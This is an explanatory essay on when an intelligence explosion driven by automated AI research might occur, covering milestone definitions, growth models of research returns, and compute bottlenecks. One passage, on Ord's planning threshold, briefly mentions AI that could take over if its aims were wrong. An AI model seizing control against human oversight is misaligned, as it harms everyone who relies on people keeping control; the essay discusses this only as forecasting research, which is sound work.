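# When an intelligence explosion might come: the breakthroughs it would need and how to state an uncertain date

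## What an intelligence explosion is and what would count as its date

An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence, driven by AI systems that do AI research. People still direct the design of new AI models, with growing help from existing ones. If models came to do enough of that work themselves, better models could produce still better ones, faster each time. Nobody knows whether this will happen, and forecasters who expect it disagree by decades about when. Some of that disagreement is about how AI will develop, but some arises because an explosion has several possible starting points and people often don't say which one they mean.

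### How AI models improve

An AI model is a very large set of numbers that computers adjust, over weeks or months, until the model predicts text well and solves practice problems. Developers can make the next model better by using more computing power, better algorithms (designs and training methods) or better data, such as worked solutions and problems with checkable answers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms reduced the training effort needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

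Most such gains come from experiments. A researcher might suspect, for example, that a model will learn faster if it meets the hard problems late in training. The researcher writes code to try this on a small model, queues the job, waits a day or two for the machines and fixes whatever crashed. The researcher then judges whether the gain is real or luck, and whether it would hold in a model a thousand times larger. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a mathematical model of AI progress from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, divides this work into two skills. Coding is the skill of turning an idea into a running experiment, and research taste is the skill of setting the direction, choosing experiments and learning from them.

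AI companies use computing power for training, experiments and inference. Training, in the narrow sense, means the final run that produces the model a company releases. Experiment compute is what researchers use to test ideas beforehand. Inference means running finished models, for customers or for the company's own staff. The final run takes a small share of the computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and basic research. Inference cost another $1.8 billion, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. All three uses need the same kinds of chips, and competition for them increases once AI systems do research, because each of those systems occupies chips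 that could have run an experiment.

### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in 1965. In steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would far surpass any human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

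Between the third step and the fourth, Ord (2026) adds a missing condition in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The process has to repeat, with the first machine designing a second, the second a third, and each one better at design than its maker. Even with this condition, Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because ideas may become harder to find, as Cunningham and colleagues object, or the loop may be held up by something that AI cannot supply.

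The argument can fail even if all its premises are true. Suppose the second machine is 40% more capable than the first, the third 20% more capable than the second, and the fourth 10% more capable than the third, with each later gain half the one before. Every machine is then more capable than the one that built it, but none ever exceeds about 2.04 times the capability of the first. Whether real gains shrink like this, hold steady or grow depends mostly on how fast ideas get harder to find compared with how fast AI researchers get better.

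Good's first premise is also stronger than the argument needs. A machine that was bad at law and poetry could still start the loop if it were good enough at AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, accordingly put a critical milestone at the point where AI can do the work of today's AI researchers. That milestone could come well before Good's ultraintelligent machine. Good wrote, in a sentence reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, that such a machine was more probable than not within the twentieth century. This first date for the argument was wrong.

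### A loop, a rate and a level

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build more capable successors. Ord uses the term very broadly, for cases ranging from humans still doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. He includes loops that only speed up progress by some multiple or soon fizzle out. The loop does not require a program that rewrites its own code. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which discusses the path from human-level AI to superintelligence, lists three routes: better code and designs, better data, and a division of labour among many AI agents.

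In a self-improvement loop, the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for making the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that more AI in the laboratory is not enough to show that this is happening. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes a system that gets better at its tasks from one that gets better at producing improvements. For example, a model that trains on its own correct solutions to algebra problems may become excellent at algebra but no better at inventing training methods.

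Progress accelerates only while its rate is rising. If AI tripled the pace of research and the pace then stayed there, that would be recursive self-improvement with very large consequences, but progress would not accelerate after the initial jump. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems are enough to speed up progress without growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. This is the wider sense of "intelligence explosion" used in the opening definition. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the phrase for a stricter case, in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. This is clear mathematically, but Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes it will literally happen, and if it never does, it has no date. Field and colleagues gave their interviewees a looser definition that mentions exponential growth, but a quantity that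 grows exponentially, such as one that doubles every year, has a constant growth rate.

Superintelligence is a level of ability. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* defines it as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. Slow, steady progress could reach that level without an intelligence explosion. An explosion could also end before reaching it. In some of the model's simulations, AI goes from fully automated research to superintelligence within months, while in others the process stalls until more chips are available. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, the intelligence explosion as the process and the "singularity" as the supposed end state.

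### Three milestones on the way

Forecasters need milestones on the way to an intelligence explosion, and the AI Futures Project has defined the most exact ones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) defines the first, the Automated Coder, as the point when a company building advanced AI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the next, the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly at the point when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The last, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, matches or exceeds the leading human experts in virtually all kinds of mental work.

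The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* defines these milestones more strictly than the plain versions above. An Automated Coder, placed in a leading AI project of the present day, must match the output of the project's human coders working without AI, while using no more than 5% of the project's computing power. A Superhuman AI Researcher must have as much research taste as a staff made up entirely of copies of the top researcher. Top-Expert-Dominating AI, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, must be able to automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States. It need not do all of those jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them using half of the country's AI chips. Placing the system in the present day keeps the standard fixed, since the jobs will change as AI takes over parts of them.

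All of these tests concern what AI could do, so a company might pass the Automated Coder mark without dismissing any engineers. Cunningham and colleagues point out that slow adoption or regulation can keep people in jobs that AI could do equally well at the same cost. Layoffs could therefore come years after the mark is passed.

### One course of events, four dates

Take an invented course of events, with years chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

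| Year | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2027 | With AI's help, a leading company makes in six months the progress that its staff alone would make in twelve |
| 2030 | AI does all of AI research, and the Superhuman AI Researcher has arrived |
| 2032 | AI matches or beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| 2037 | Economic growth in rich countries runs at several times its usual rate |

Two people can accept every line of this table and still date the explosion a decade apart, only because they define it differently. Someone who dates it from the first doubling of the pace would say 2027, while someone who waits for it to show up in the national accounts would say 2037. If every date in the table moved three years later, the explosion would still come before the end of 2039 by the definitions in the first three rows, but not by the fourth, which would move to 2040.

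In a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for the automation of all human occupations. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites these two dates as a reason not to rely on expert opinion. A machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do every job, so much of the 69-year gap must come from how the questions were worded rather than from beliefs about machines.

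Field and colleagues interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025, and 17 of them described a similar progression, from tools that speed researchers up, to systems that handle parts of the research on their own, to full research cycles with no human in them. They disagreed about the dates, and university researchers doubted explosive growth more than those from the leading companies. Some of this disagreement would remain even if everyone used the same definition.

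Even the first row of the table is hard to date. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. So the first doubling has happened if it can have any cause and need only occur at one company, but not if AI alone must produce it.

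Forecasters often divide AI progress into two periods. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), "timelines" means the time until the Automated Coder or the Superhuman AI Researcher, and "takeoff" means the time from there to superintelligence and beyond. A person may expect long timelines and still expect a very quick takeoff.

### Thresholds without a sharp edge

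Agreeing on a row of the table does not always settle the year, because the change may have no sharp boundary. Ord illustrates this in *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Hikers see a mountain rising through a cloud and discuss what it will be like inside the cloud and above it. Hours later they notice a faint haze and wonder whether they are in the cloud yet. The mist thickens until they can see only eight metres, then slowly thins. They are clearly inside the cloud at one point and clearly above it later, but no single step takes them into or out of it. The terms are still useful, because the hikers rope themselves together for the cloud and pack cameras for the view above it.

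Ord compares human-level AI to a cloud and superintelligence to the air above it. The concepts are most useful for planning from a distance and least useful inside the cloud, where Ord thinks AI may already be. A piece in *Nature*, for example, has argued that current systems count as artificial general intelligence. If the threshold is vague by two years, that matters little to someone whose credible range runs from 2027 to 2050, but it matters a lot to someone asking whether AI crossed the threshold last spring.

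A threshold can be dated precisely when it names a quantity that somebody already measures and a number for that quantity to pass. Examples are "the first calendar year in which US output grows by 10%" and a given score on a fixed public test. The Automated Coder is precisely defined but harder to date. No company will ever face the choice between all its engineers and all its AI, so outsiders have to guess what it would choose. The phrase "virtually all" in the definition of Top-Expert-Dominating AI is vague, and although replacing it with 95% of remote jobs would make the threshold precise, nobody is likely to test it.

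Self-sustaining acceleration is even harder to date. A rise in a growth rate takes time to show, so people would learn of it afterwards. "Self-sustaining" also refers to what would happen if human labour and computing power stopped growing, but companies keep adding both, so the date has to be estimated with a model fitted to the data and will change when the model changes. There may also be more than one such date, since Cunningham and colleagues allow that the loop can be strong enough at one time and too weak later.

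The thresholds that are easiest to date precisely tend to be poor ones to plan by, because most of the decisions have been made by the time an output figure arrives. Ord's threshold in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* is less precise but more relevant. It is the point where AI changes civilisation dramatically, for instance because it could take over if its aims were wrong, or has doubled the world's rate of technological progress. Most plans need to produce results before then.

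### What an explosion needs, and what only helps

The same care applies to the capabilities that people list as missing from today's AI. For each one, it helps to ask what would happen to the explosion if AI never gained it.

An intelligence explosion can't happen unless AI has certain capabilities. For example, if people must always choose the experiments, and choosing takes one day of a five-day week, then AI that does the other four days' work instantly makes research five times faster. Research can't get any faster than that, however good the AI becomes at coding. For research to keep accelerating, AI must also take over choosing the experiments or keep reducing the time people need to choose them.

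Other capabilities would speed up the process but are not required for it. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, expects AI that designs and manufactures chips, and automates the wider economy, to shorten the time to superintelligence. The model leaves these capabilities out and still produces fast takeoffs in some runs. But if better software cannot sustain an acceleration on a given stock of chips, automated chip-making becomes necessary.

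Continual learning (learning on the job, as a human employee does) and data efficiency (learning from as few examples as people need) are the hardest breakthroughs to place. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the model's forecasters, considers these the two most plausible gaps in current methods but doubts that research has to wait for either. A fleet of working agents could pool its experience, and large file systems and frequent retraining might replace memory. Kokotajlo expects breakthroughs of this kind soon after AI research speeds up, which would make them results of the speedup.

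Other abilities matter only for what comes after an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which find better algorithms, from broad ones, which do most of the economy's work, and consider a world in which only the narrow ones accelerate. In that world, the 2030 row of the table could come true and the 2037 row could still fail. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a century of technological progress in a few years, with dangers that include new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracies. Much of that would take skill in biology, engineering or politics, which an AI researcher doesn't need.

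Putting a capability in the wrong group distorts a forecast. Suppose someone gives human-level continual learning a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2039. If an explosion cannot happen without it, the chance of an explosion by then is at most 50%, however likely the other requirements are to be met. That limit doesn't apply if continual learning would only help.

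## When automated research speeds itself up

Even if AI had every capability needed for AI research, progress would accelerate only if each software improvement added more to research output than the next improvement required. Most quantitative work on intelligence explosions studies this condition with the same simple growth model, which the economist Charles Jones developed in the 1990s to explain how research drives economic growth.

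### The growth model

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) applies the model to AI in this form:

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

- A is the software level, meaning how much research work AI can do on a fixed stock of chips.
- dA/dt is the speed at which the software level rises.
- E is research effort, the amount of research labour at work at a given moment, whether human or AI.
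- λ (lambda) measures how much it helps to add researchers who work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of one another's work.
- β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same effort always yields the same percentage improvement. The higher β is, the faster that percentage shrinks as the software gets better.

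The returns to software research, r, equal λ divided by β. Each time cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles, the software level doubles r times.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of the software level is then proportional to A^(λ − β). This growth rate rises as the software improves if r is above 1, stays constant if r is 1, and falls if r is below 1.

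The dividing line is at r = 1 because each doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much new research as the one before, while the AI workforce doubles r times. If r is above 1, the workforce more than doubles, so the next doubling of cumulative research takes less time.

Acceleration can be gradual even when λ exceeds β. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives an example in which the difference is 0.39. The software level must then double about 8.5 times, a gain of roughly 370-fold, before the growth rate is ten times as high.

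### A worked example

This example assumes that λ is 1, so that the software level equals cumulative research effort to the power r, and that the first doubling after full automation takes four months. Each later doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers can work on it. If r is 1.5, each doubling requires 1.59 times as much work as the last and has twice the workers, so it takes 79% as long. The doublings take 4 months, 3.2 months, 2.5 months, 2 months and so on, and their total never exceeds about 19 months, however many there are.

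| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | Time for infinitely many doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 17 months | 19 months |
| 1.07 | 4% shorter | 33 months | 7.5 years |
| 1.01 | 0.7% shorter | 39 months | 49 years |
| 1 | The same | 40 months | Never |
| 0.9 | 8% longer | 58 months | Never |

The last column gives the model's "singularity" date, which is extremely sensitive to r. Suppose AI takes over all AI research at the start of 2030. With r = 1.07, the model reaches infinity in mid-2037. With r = 1.05 it does so in the spring of 2040, and with r = 1.01 in 2078. Nobody can measure r to within 0.02, so nobody could use this model to determine whether a singularity would come by the end of 2039, even if they knew exactly when AI had taken over the research.

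The date of a thousandfold improvement depends much less on r than the date of a singularity does. Lowering r from 1.07 to 0.9 removes the explosion altogether but delays the thousandfold improvement by only about two years. Forecasts of a particular level of software depend more on the length of the first doubling than on r. If the first doubling takes eight months instead of four, every time in the table doubles.

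The pace also depends on more than r. If λ is 0.5 and β is lower too, so that r is still 1.5, the doublings take a total of 37 months instead of 19.

### Ceilings, cycles and luck

No software can improve forever, because chips perform a finite number of operations each second and every task needs some minimum number of them. According to *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), Chan and colleagues argue that automated AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, but they regard infinite progress in finite time as the point where their model breaks down, not as a prediction.

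If software efficiency has a ceiling, progress can accelerate for a while but must slow down near it, so the room left for improvement matters as well as r. If the best possible software were 16 times as efficient as the software at the moment of full automation, efficiency could double only four times. Even if the ceiling had no effect until the very end, those four doublings would take about 12 months with r = 1.5 and 15 months with r = 1.07. With room for a millionfold improvement, or 20 doublings, they would take about 19 months with r = 1.5 and four and a half years with r = 1.07.

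Improvement also comes in steps, because a better training method makes AI researchers more productive only once a company has trained a new model with it and put that model to work. Suppose each doubling needs a new model and no model can arrive in less than a month. With r = 1.5, the first seven doublings take just under 16 months, and from then on the software level doubles once a month. This growth is very fast, but its rate is constant, so the software level never reaches infinity.

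The date also depends on luck. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* replaces smooth progress with separate improvements that arrive at random times, so the date would be uncertain even if everyone knew r. We can roughly estimate the size of this effect by treating each doubling in the worked example as a single discovery with a constant chance of arriving each day. The total time then has a standard deviation of about 7 months with r = 1.5 and 14 months with r = 1.07. A real doubling combines many discoveries, which would even out some of the luck. By comparison, lowering r from 1.07 to 1.05 adds 33 months to the total time.

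### The evidence about r

Researchers estimate r from history by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson did this for several areas of AI in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which Forethought published in March 2025, and arrived at a range of 1 to 4 for r. They assumed that AI had already taken over all AI research. If so, and if nothing else were in short supply, their range would make an explosion likely.

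Other estimates are less favourable, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several of them. In 2025, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used progress in computer vision to estimate r at 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6). In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho used computer chess to estimate it at 0.83 (0.53 to 1.12). Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, found 1.89 for language models (1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09). Together, these figures favour a value above 1, but not conclusively.

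Ho and Whitfill also warn that their measures of both research inputs and outputs are very imperfect. The choice of inputs alone can move r from one side of 1 to the other. Tadepalli's central estimate is that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year. Staff at the leading companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, and dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of staff gives r = 1.07. Counting experiment compute as an input too lowers r to 0.8. But research and engineering staff across the sector have grown by only about 23% a year, and using that rate instead gives 4.4. Which figure is best depends partly on whether a company's progress comes from its own staff or from ideas produced across the field.

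### Two conditions instead of one

The basic model has another weakness, which better data would not fix. It treats many weak researchers as a perfect substitute for one strong researcher. As Tadepalli points out, this implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It also implies that enough copies of a weak AI could do anything a stronger AI can.

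Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of computing power on the tasks it can do. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough:

Efficiency: r_E = λη / β > 1

Capability: r_C = λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

Here λ and β mean the same as before, but A now stands for the general level of AI technology. When A rises by 1%, the work done per unit of computing power rises by η% (eta), and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ% (mu). σ (sigma) measures how far extra work on one task can make up for a shortage on another. At σ = 0, extra work cannot help at all, and the task in shortest supply limits progress. The smaller of r_E and r_C determines whether progress eventually accelerates.

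Efficiency is not enough, because the work left to people limits the pace. When that work takes one day in five, as in the earlier example of choosing experiments, the limit is fivefold if σ is 0 and about 62-fold at Tadepalli's central value of 0.61. The higher limit allows a great deal of progress, but it rises further only when AI learns to do more of the tasks.

Capability is not enough either. Imagine a company with 1,000 human researchers and chips that can do the work of another 9,000. Even if AI learns to do every task, the company has the equivalent of only 10,000 researchers. As ideas get harder to find, a fixed workforce makes ever slower progress. Only greater efficiency lets the same chips run more AI researchers, much as population growth adds human ones.

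### What the estimates give

The symbols η, μ and β are not directly observable, but Tadepalli shows that both conditions can be rewritten using growth rates that are:

r_E = g_ν / g_R

r_C = (k × s × g_h) / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

The growth rate of efficiency, g_ν, is 0.92 a year, and the growth rate of research staff, g_R, is 0.86. These rates are continuously compounded, so 0.86 means growth of about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the first by the second gives r_E = 1.07. At that value, doubling all the research done so far would make AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the factor of 2 needed to sustain the pace of progress.

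The capability estimate relies on time horizons, the lengths of the tasks that AI models can complete. Time horizons have grown at a rate g_h of 1.93 a year since 2023, doubling every 131 days. Better software accounts for about 46% of that growth (the share s), and more computing power for the rest. The number k describes how research work is spread over short and long tasks. Tadepalli's value for k, 1.31, implies that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. With σ at 0.61, r_C is 3.45, well above 1.

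All of these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of them from ranges that span the published evidence.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, r_E | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability, r_C | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both conditions | – | – | 49% |

An explosion occurred in 49% of the draws. Efficiency alone fell short in 37%, capability alone in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli cautions that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on how the ranges were chosen and on a model that leaves things out.

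The growth rate of efficiency is the main source of uncertainty about whether an explosion happens. Knowing it would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%. The rest comes from how the inputs combine. An explosion happened in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The central value of 1.07 also depends on Tadepalli's judgement about how to combine four published growth rates for efficiency, which range from 0.09 to 1.17 a year. He gave half the weight to the highest rate, because it measures the cost of running AI, and split the rest equally among the other three. If all four had equal weight, r_E would be 0.92 and there would be no explosion. Without the lowest rate, r_E would be 1.26. The finding that r_E is close to 1 is therefore more reliable than the finding that it is above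 1.

### How much the estimates assume

Tadepalli's model holds η, μ and σ constant, however advanced AI becomes. Cunningham and colleagues think it likely that such quantities change, and describe how a loop could accelerate for a time and then stall. Suppose half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one that it cannot. A tenfold improvement in the first process cuts the total cost by a factor of 1.8. Another tenfold improvement raises that factor only to 1.98, and further progress cannot raise it past 2. Some processes also have low limits of their own. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50% of the chip's maximum speed, it can get at most twice as fast.

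Treating quantities as constant could also make an explosion look too unlikely. In Tadepalli's model, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. If AI took over the last of those tasks, the capability condition would no longer apply and whether an explosion happened would depend on efficiency alone. This would raise the share of draws that produce an explosion from 49% to 56%. The model also treats AI with better research taste than any human only as more efficient at choosing experiments.

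The capability estimate, r_C, stays above 1 when several of its inputs are changed one at a time. Time horizons grew more slowly over 2019 to 2025 than they have since 2023, and using the slower trend lowers r_C from 3.45 to 2.3. Setting σ to 0 lowers it to 1.3. The value of k rests on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and including all tasks over one hour lowers k to 0.52 and r_C to 1.4. But with both the lower k and σ = 0, r_C falls to about 0.5. These values are plausible, since nobody has estimated σ for AI research, and Tadepalli took it from models of the wider economy.

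A more serious problem is that the model assumes longer tasks are always harder for AI, so that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. The tasks used to measure time horizons have clear goals and automatic scoring, while much research does not. An expert might take an hour to decide which of two ideas deserves a month of a company's computing power, and AI could remain bad at such decisions long after it learns to write software that takes people weeks. If such tasks made up even a small, fixed share of research, the share that only people can do would stop shrinking and the capability condition would fail. A direct count of the research tasks AI can do would be better evidence. Anthropic has sorted its own model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each one, but it has published only the totals.

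Both estimates also extrapolate from a period when people did nearly all the research, and their number and computing power grew every year. In a software intelligence explosion, AI would do the research, and progress would have to continue on a fixed stock of chips. The lowest of the four efficiency rates, 0.09 a year, counts only gains that do not depend on larger training runs. If other gains stopped when computing power stopped growing, r_E would be about 0.1, and an explosion would be impossible. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected ever larger ones, and might find other methods if they had to. Tadepalli's model also omits the computing power needed for experiments, which could hold back progress even if both conditions were met.

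One bias may instead make the estimate of r_E too low. Strictly, r compares software progress with growth in all the research done so far, but Tadepalli uses growth in current staff. The two growth rates are equal only if staff has grown at a steady rate for a long time. If hiring sped up after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, total research has grown more slowly than staff, and r_E should be somewhat higher than 1.07.

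### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

Tadepalli's conditions describe where progress leads in the long run, as AI technology keeps advancing. Cunningham and colleagues study whether the loop can sustain an acceleration today. They measure the strength of the loop by multiplying three effects, and progress accelerates by itself if the product is greater than 1:

1. how much algorithmic efficiency improves when research effort rises
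2. how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
3. how much more capable AI becomes when algorithmic efficiency improves.

They set the first effect at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale, and get about 6.5. The second must therefore be at least 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index must raise research effort by at least about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

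The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. Faster engineering also does not speed up research by the same factor, because research needs computing power as well.

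But 9% is an average, and the latest points may have raised productivity more than the earlier ones. If the first eight points had made engineers only 15% more productive and the last eight had brought the total to fourfold, each of the last eight would have raised productivity by about 17%. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably growing, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Their result is compatible with Tadepalli's, because a loop that is too weak to sustain itself now could become strong enough once AI does more of the research.

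Revenue could also strengthen the loop, because more capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data. In the extended model of Cunningham and colleagues, the contributions add up, so a software loop with a strength of 0.8 would be enough for an intelligence explosion if revenue added another 0.3. This would not count as a software intelligence explosion, because it would depend on revenue too. It would probably be slower than one, because companies have to raise the money and build the data centres.

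A company's spending gives another estimate of the second effect. Older studies imply that one extra point on the index is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the same AI. If a company spends a tenth of its research budget on running AI researchers, one point raises its research effort by only 1.5% to 3%. For one point to raise it by 15%, the company would have to spend at least half of the budget on AI researchers. This assumes that the company divides its money sensibly between people, experiments and AI labour.

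No company publishes that share, but it seems to be rising quickly from a low level. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less.

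## Algorithmic efficiency and computing power for experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments, so it can't be used to tell whether a software intelligence explosion would stall for lack of it. If many capable researchers share too little compute, they will spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

### Ten times the researchers on the same chips

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough chips for 1,000 experiments a week, then gains 9,000 equally good researchers but no more chips. If nobody can make progress without an experiment of their own, research goes no faster. Economists would call researchers and chips complements in this case, because more of one is of little use without more of the other. But the newcomers might help the company learn more from each experiment. They could work out some results in advance, design tests that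 answer several questions at once, and check the code before running it. The more this helps, the closer researchers and chips come to being substitutes.

The elasticity of substitution puts a number on this, as Tadepalli's σ does for research tasks. At 0, extra researchers add nothing without extra chips. Between 0 and 1, they speed research up only to a fixed ceiling, and at 1 or more there is no ceiling. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* works out the ceilings for the case where researchers and chips matter equally at the start, using a standard formula:

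speed of research = (½ × L^ρ + ½ × C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

L and C are research labour and experiment compute, as multiples of today's amounts. The elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). Holding C at 1 gives these results:

| Elasticity | Speed with ten times the researchers | Speed with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× |
| 0.71 | 2.4× | 6× |
| 0.87 | 2.9× | 100× |
| 1 | 3.2× | No limit |
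| 2 | 4.3× | No limit |

With ten times the researchers, elasticities of 0.71 and 1 give research speeds of 2.4 and 3.2 times today's, which would be hard to tell apart in practice. With unlimited researchers, research can reach at most six times today's speed if the elasticity is 0.71, but has no speed limit if it is 1. So a company could watch AI speed up its research for years without learning whether there was a ceiling. Economists' estimates of the elasticity, which Davidson cites second-hand, run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would put the ceiling between two and a hundred times today's speed.

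### Opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of this elasticity for AI companies. They collected 27 company-years of data on staff numbers, wages, computing power and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that time computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. The more easily a company can replace staff time with computing power, the more its computing power per employee should rise in response. If computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages and its use per employee rises by 2%, the elasticity is 2.

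This calculation gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes researchers and chips strong substitutes. Larger models may need larger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu repeated the calculation, replacing raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its biggest model. The elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value for perfect complements.

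The answers differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions. A unit of computing power became cheaper, but the biggest models grew so quickly that the price of one near-full-size experiment rose, and rose faster than wages. Meanwhile, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. If the unit price is the right measure, they were switching to a cheaper substitute for labor, but if the price of an experiment is, they were paying more for something they couldn't do without.

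I would not put much weight on either number.

Companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. With that ratio fixed, the number of near-full-size experiments never changes in the data, and they acknowledge that this could make the estimate of −0.10 badly wrong. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI in the same year suggest that final training runs took only a tenth of the research and development budget. The estimate of 2.58 is fragile too. It dropped to 0.89, below the dividing line of 1, when Whitfill and Wu changed how they priced computing power.

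Whether a software intelligence explosion is possible depends mainly on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the biggest models. If they do, and the elasticity is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

### A formula between the extremes

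Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses a formula with an elasticity of exactly 1 in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

speed of algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

With ten times the labour and the same chips, algorithms improve about 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55). Greenblatt also considers labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 somewhat plausible, which would make algorithms improve about 5 times and 2 times as fast. Overall AI progress speeds up by less, because Greenblatt estimates that only about two thirds of it comes from algorithms and the rest from larger training runs. If training runs keep growing at their old pace, a 3.5-fold speedup in algorithms makes overall progress about 2.7 times as fast.

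"Labour" here means how fast the staff work, so ten times the labour means the same staff doing everything ten times as quickly. That is worth much more than having ten times as many people. Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold.

The exponents are informed guesses. In an earlier version, titled *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, Greenblatt estimated that researchers with a tenth of the computing power would work about 2.5 times slower. That estimate, based partly on poll questions, gave computing power an exponent of 0.4, since 10^0.4 is about 2.5.

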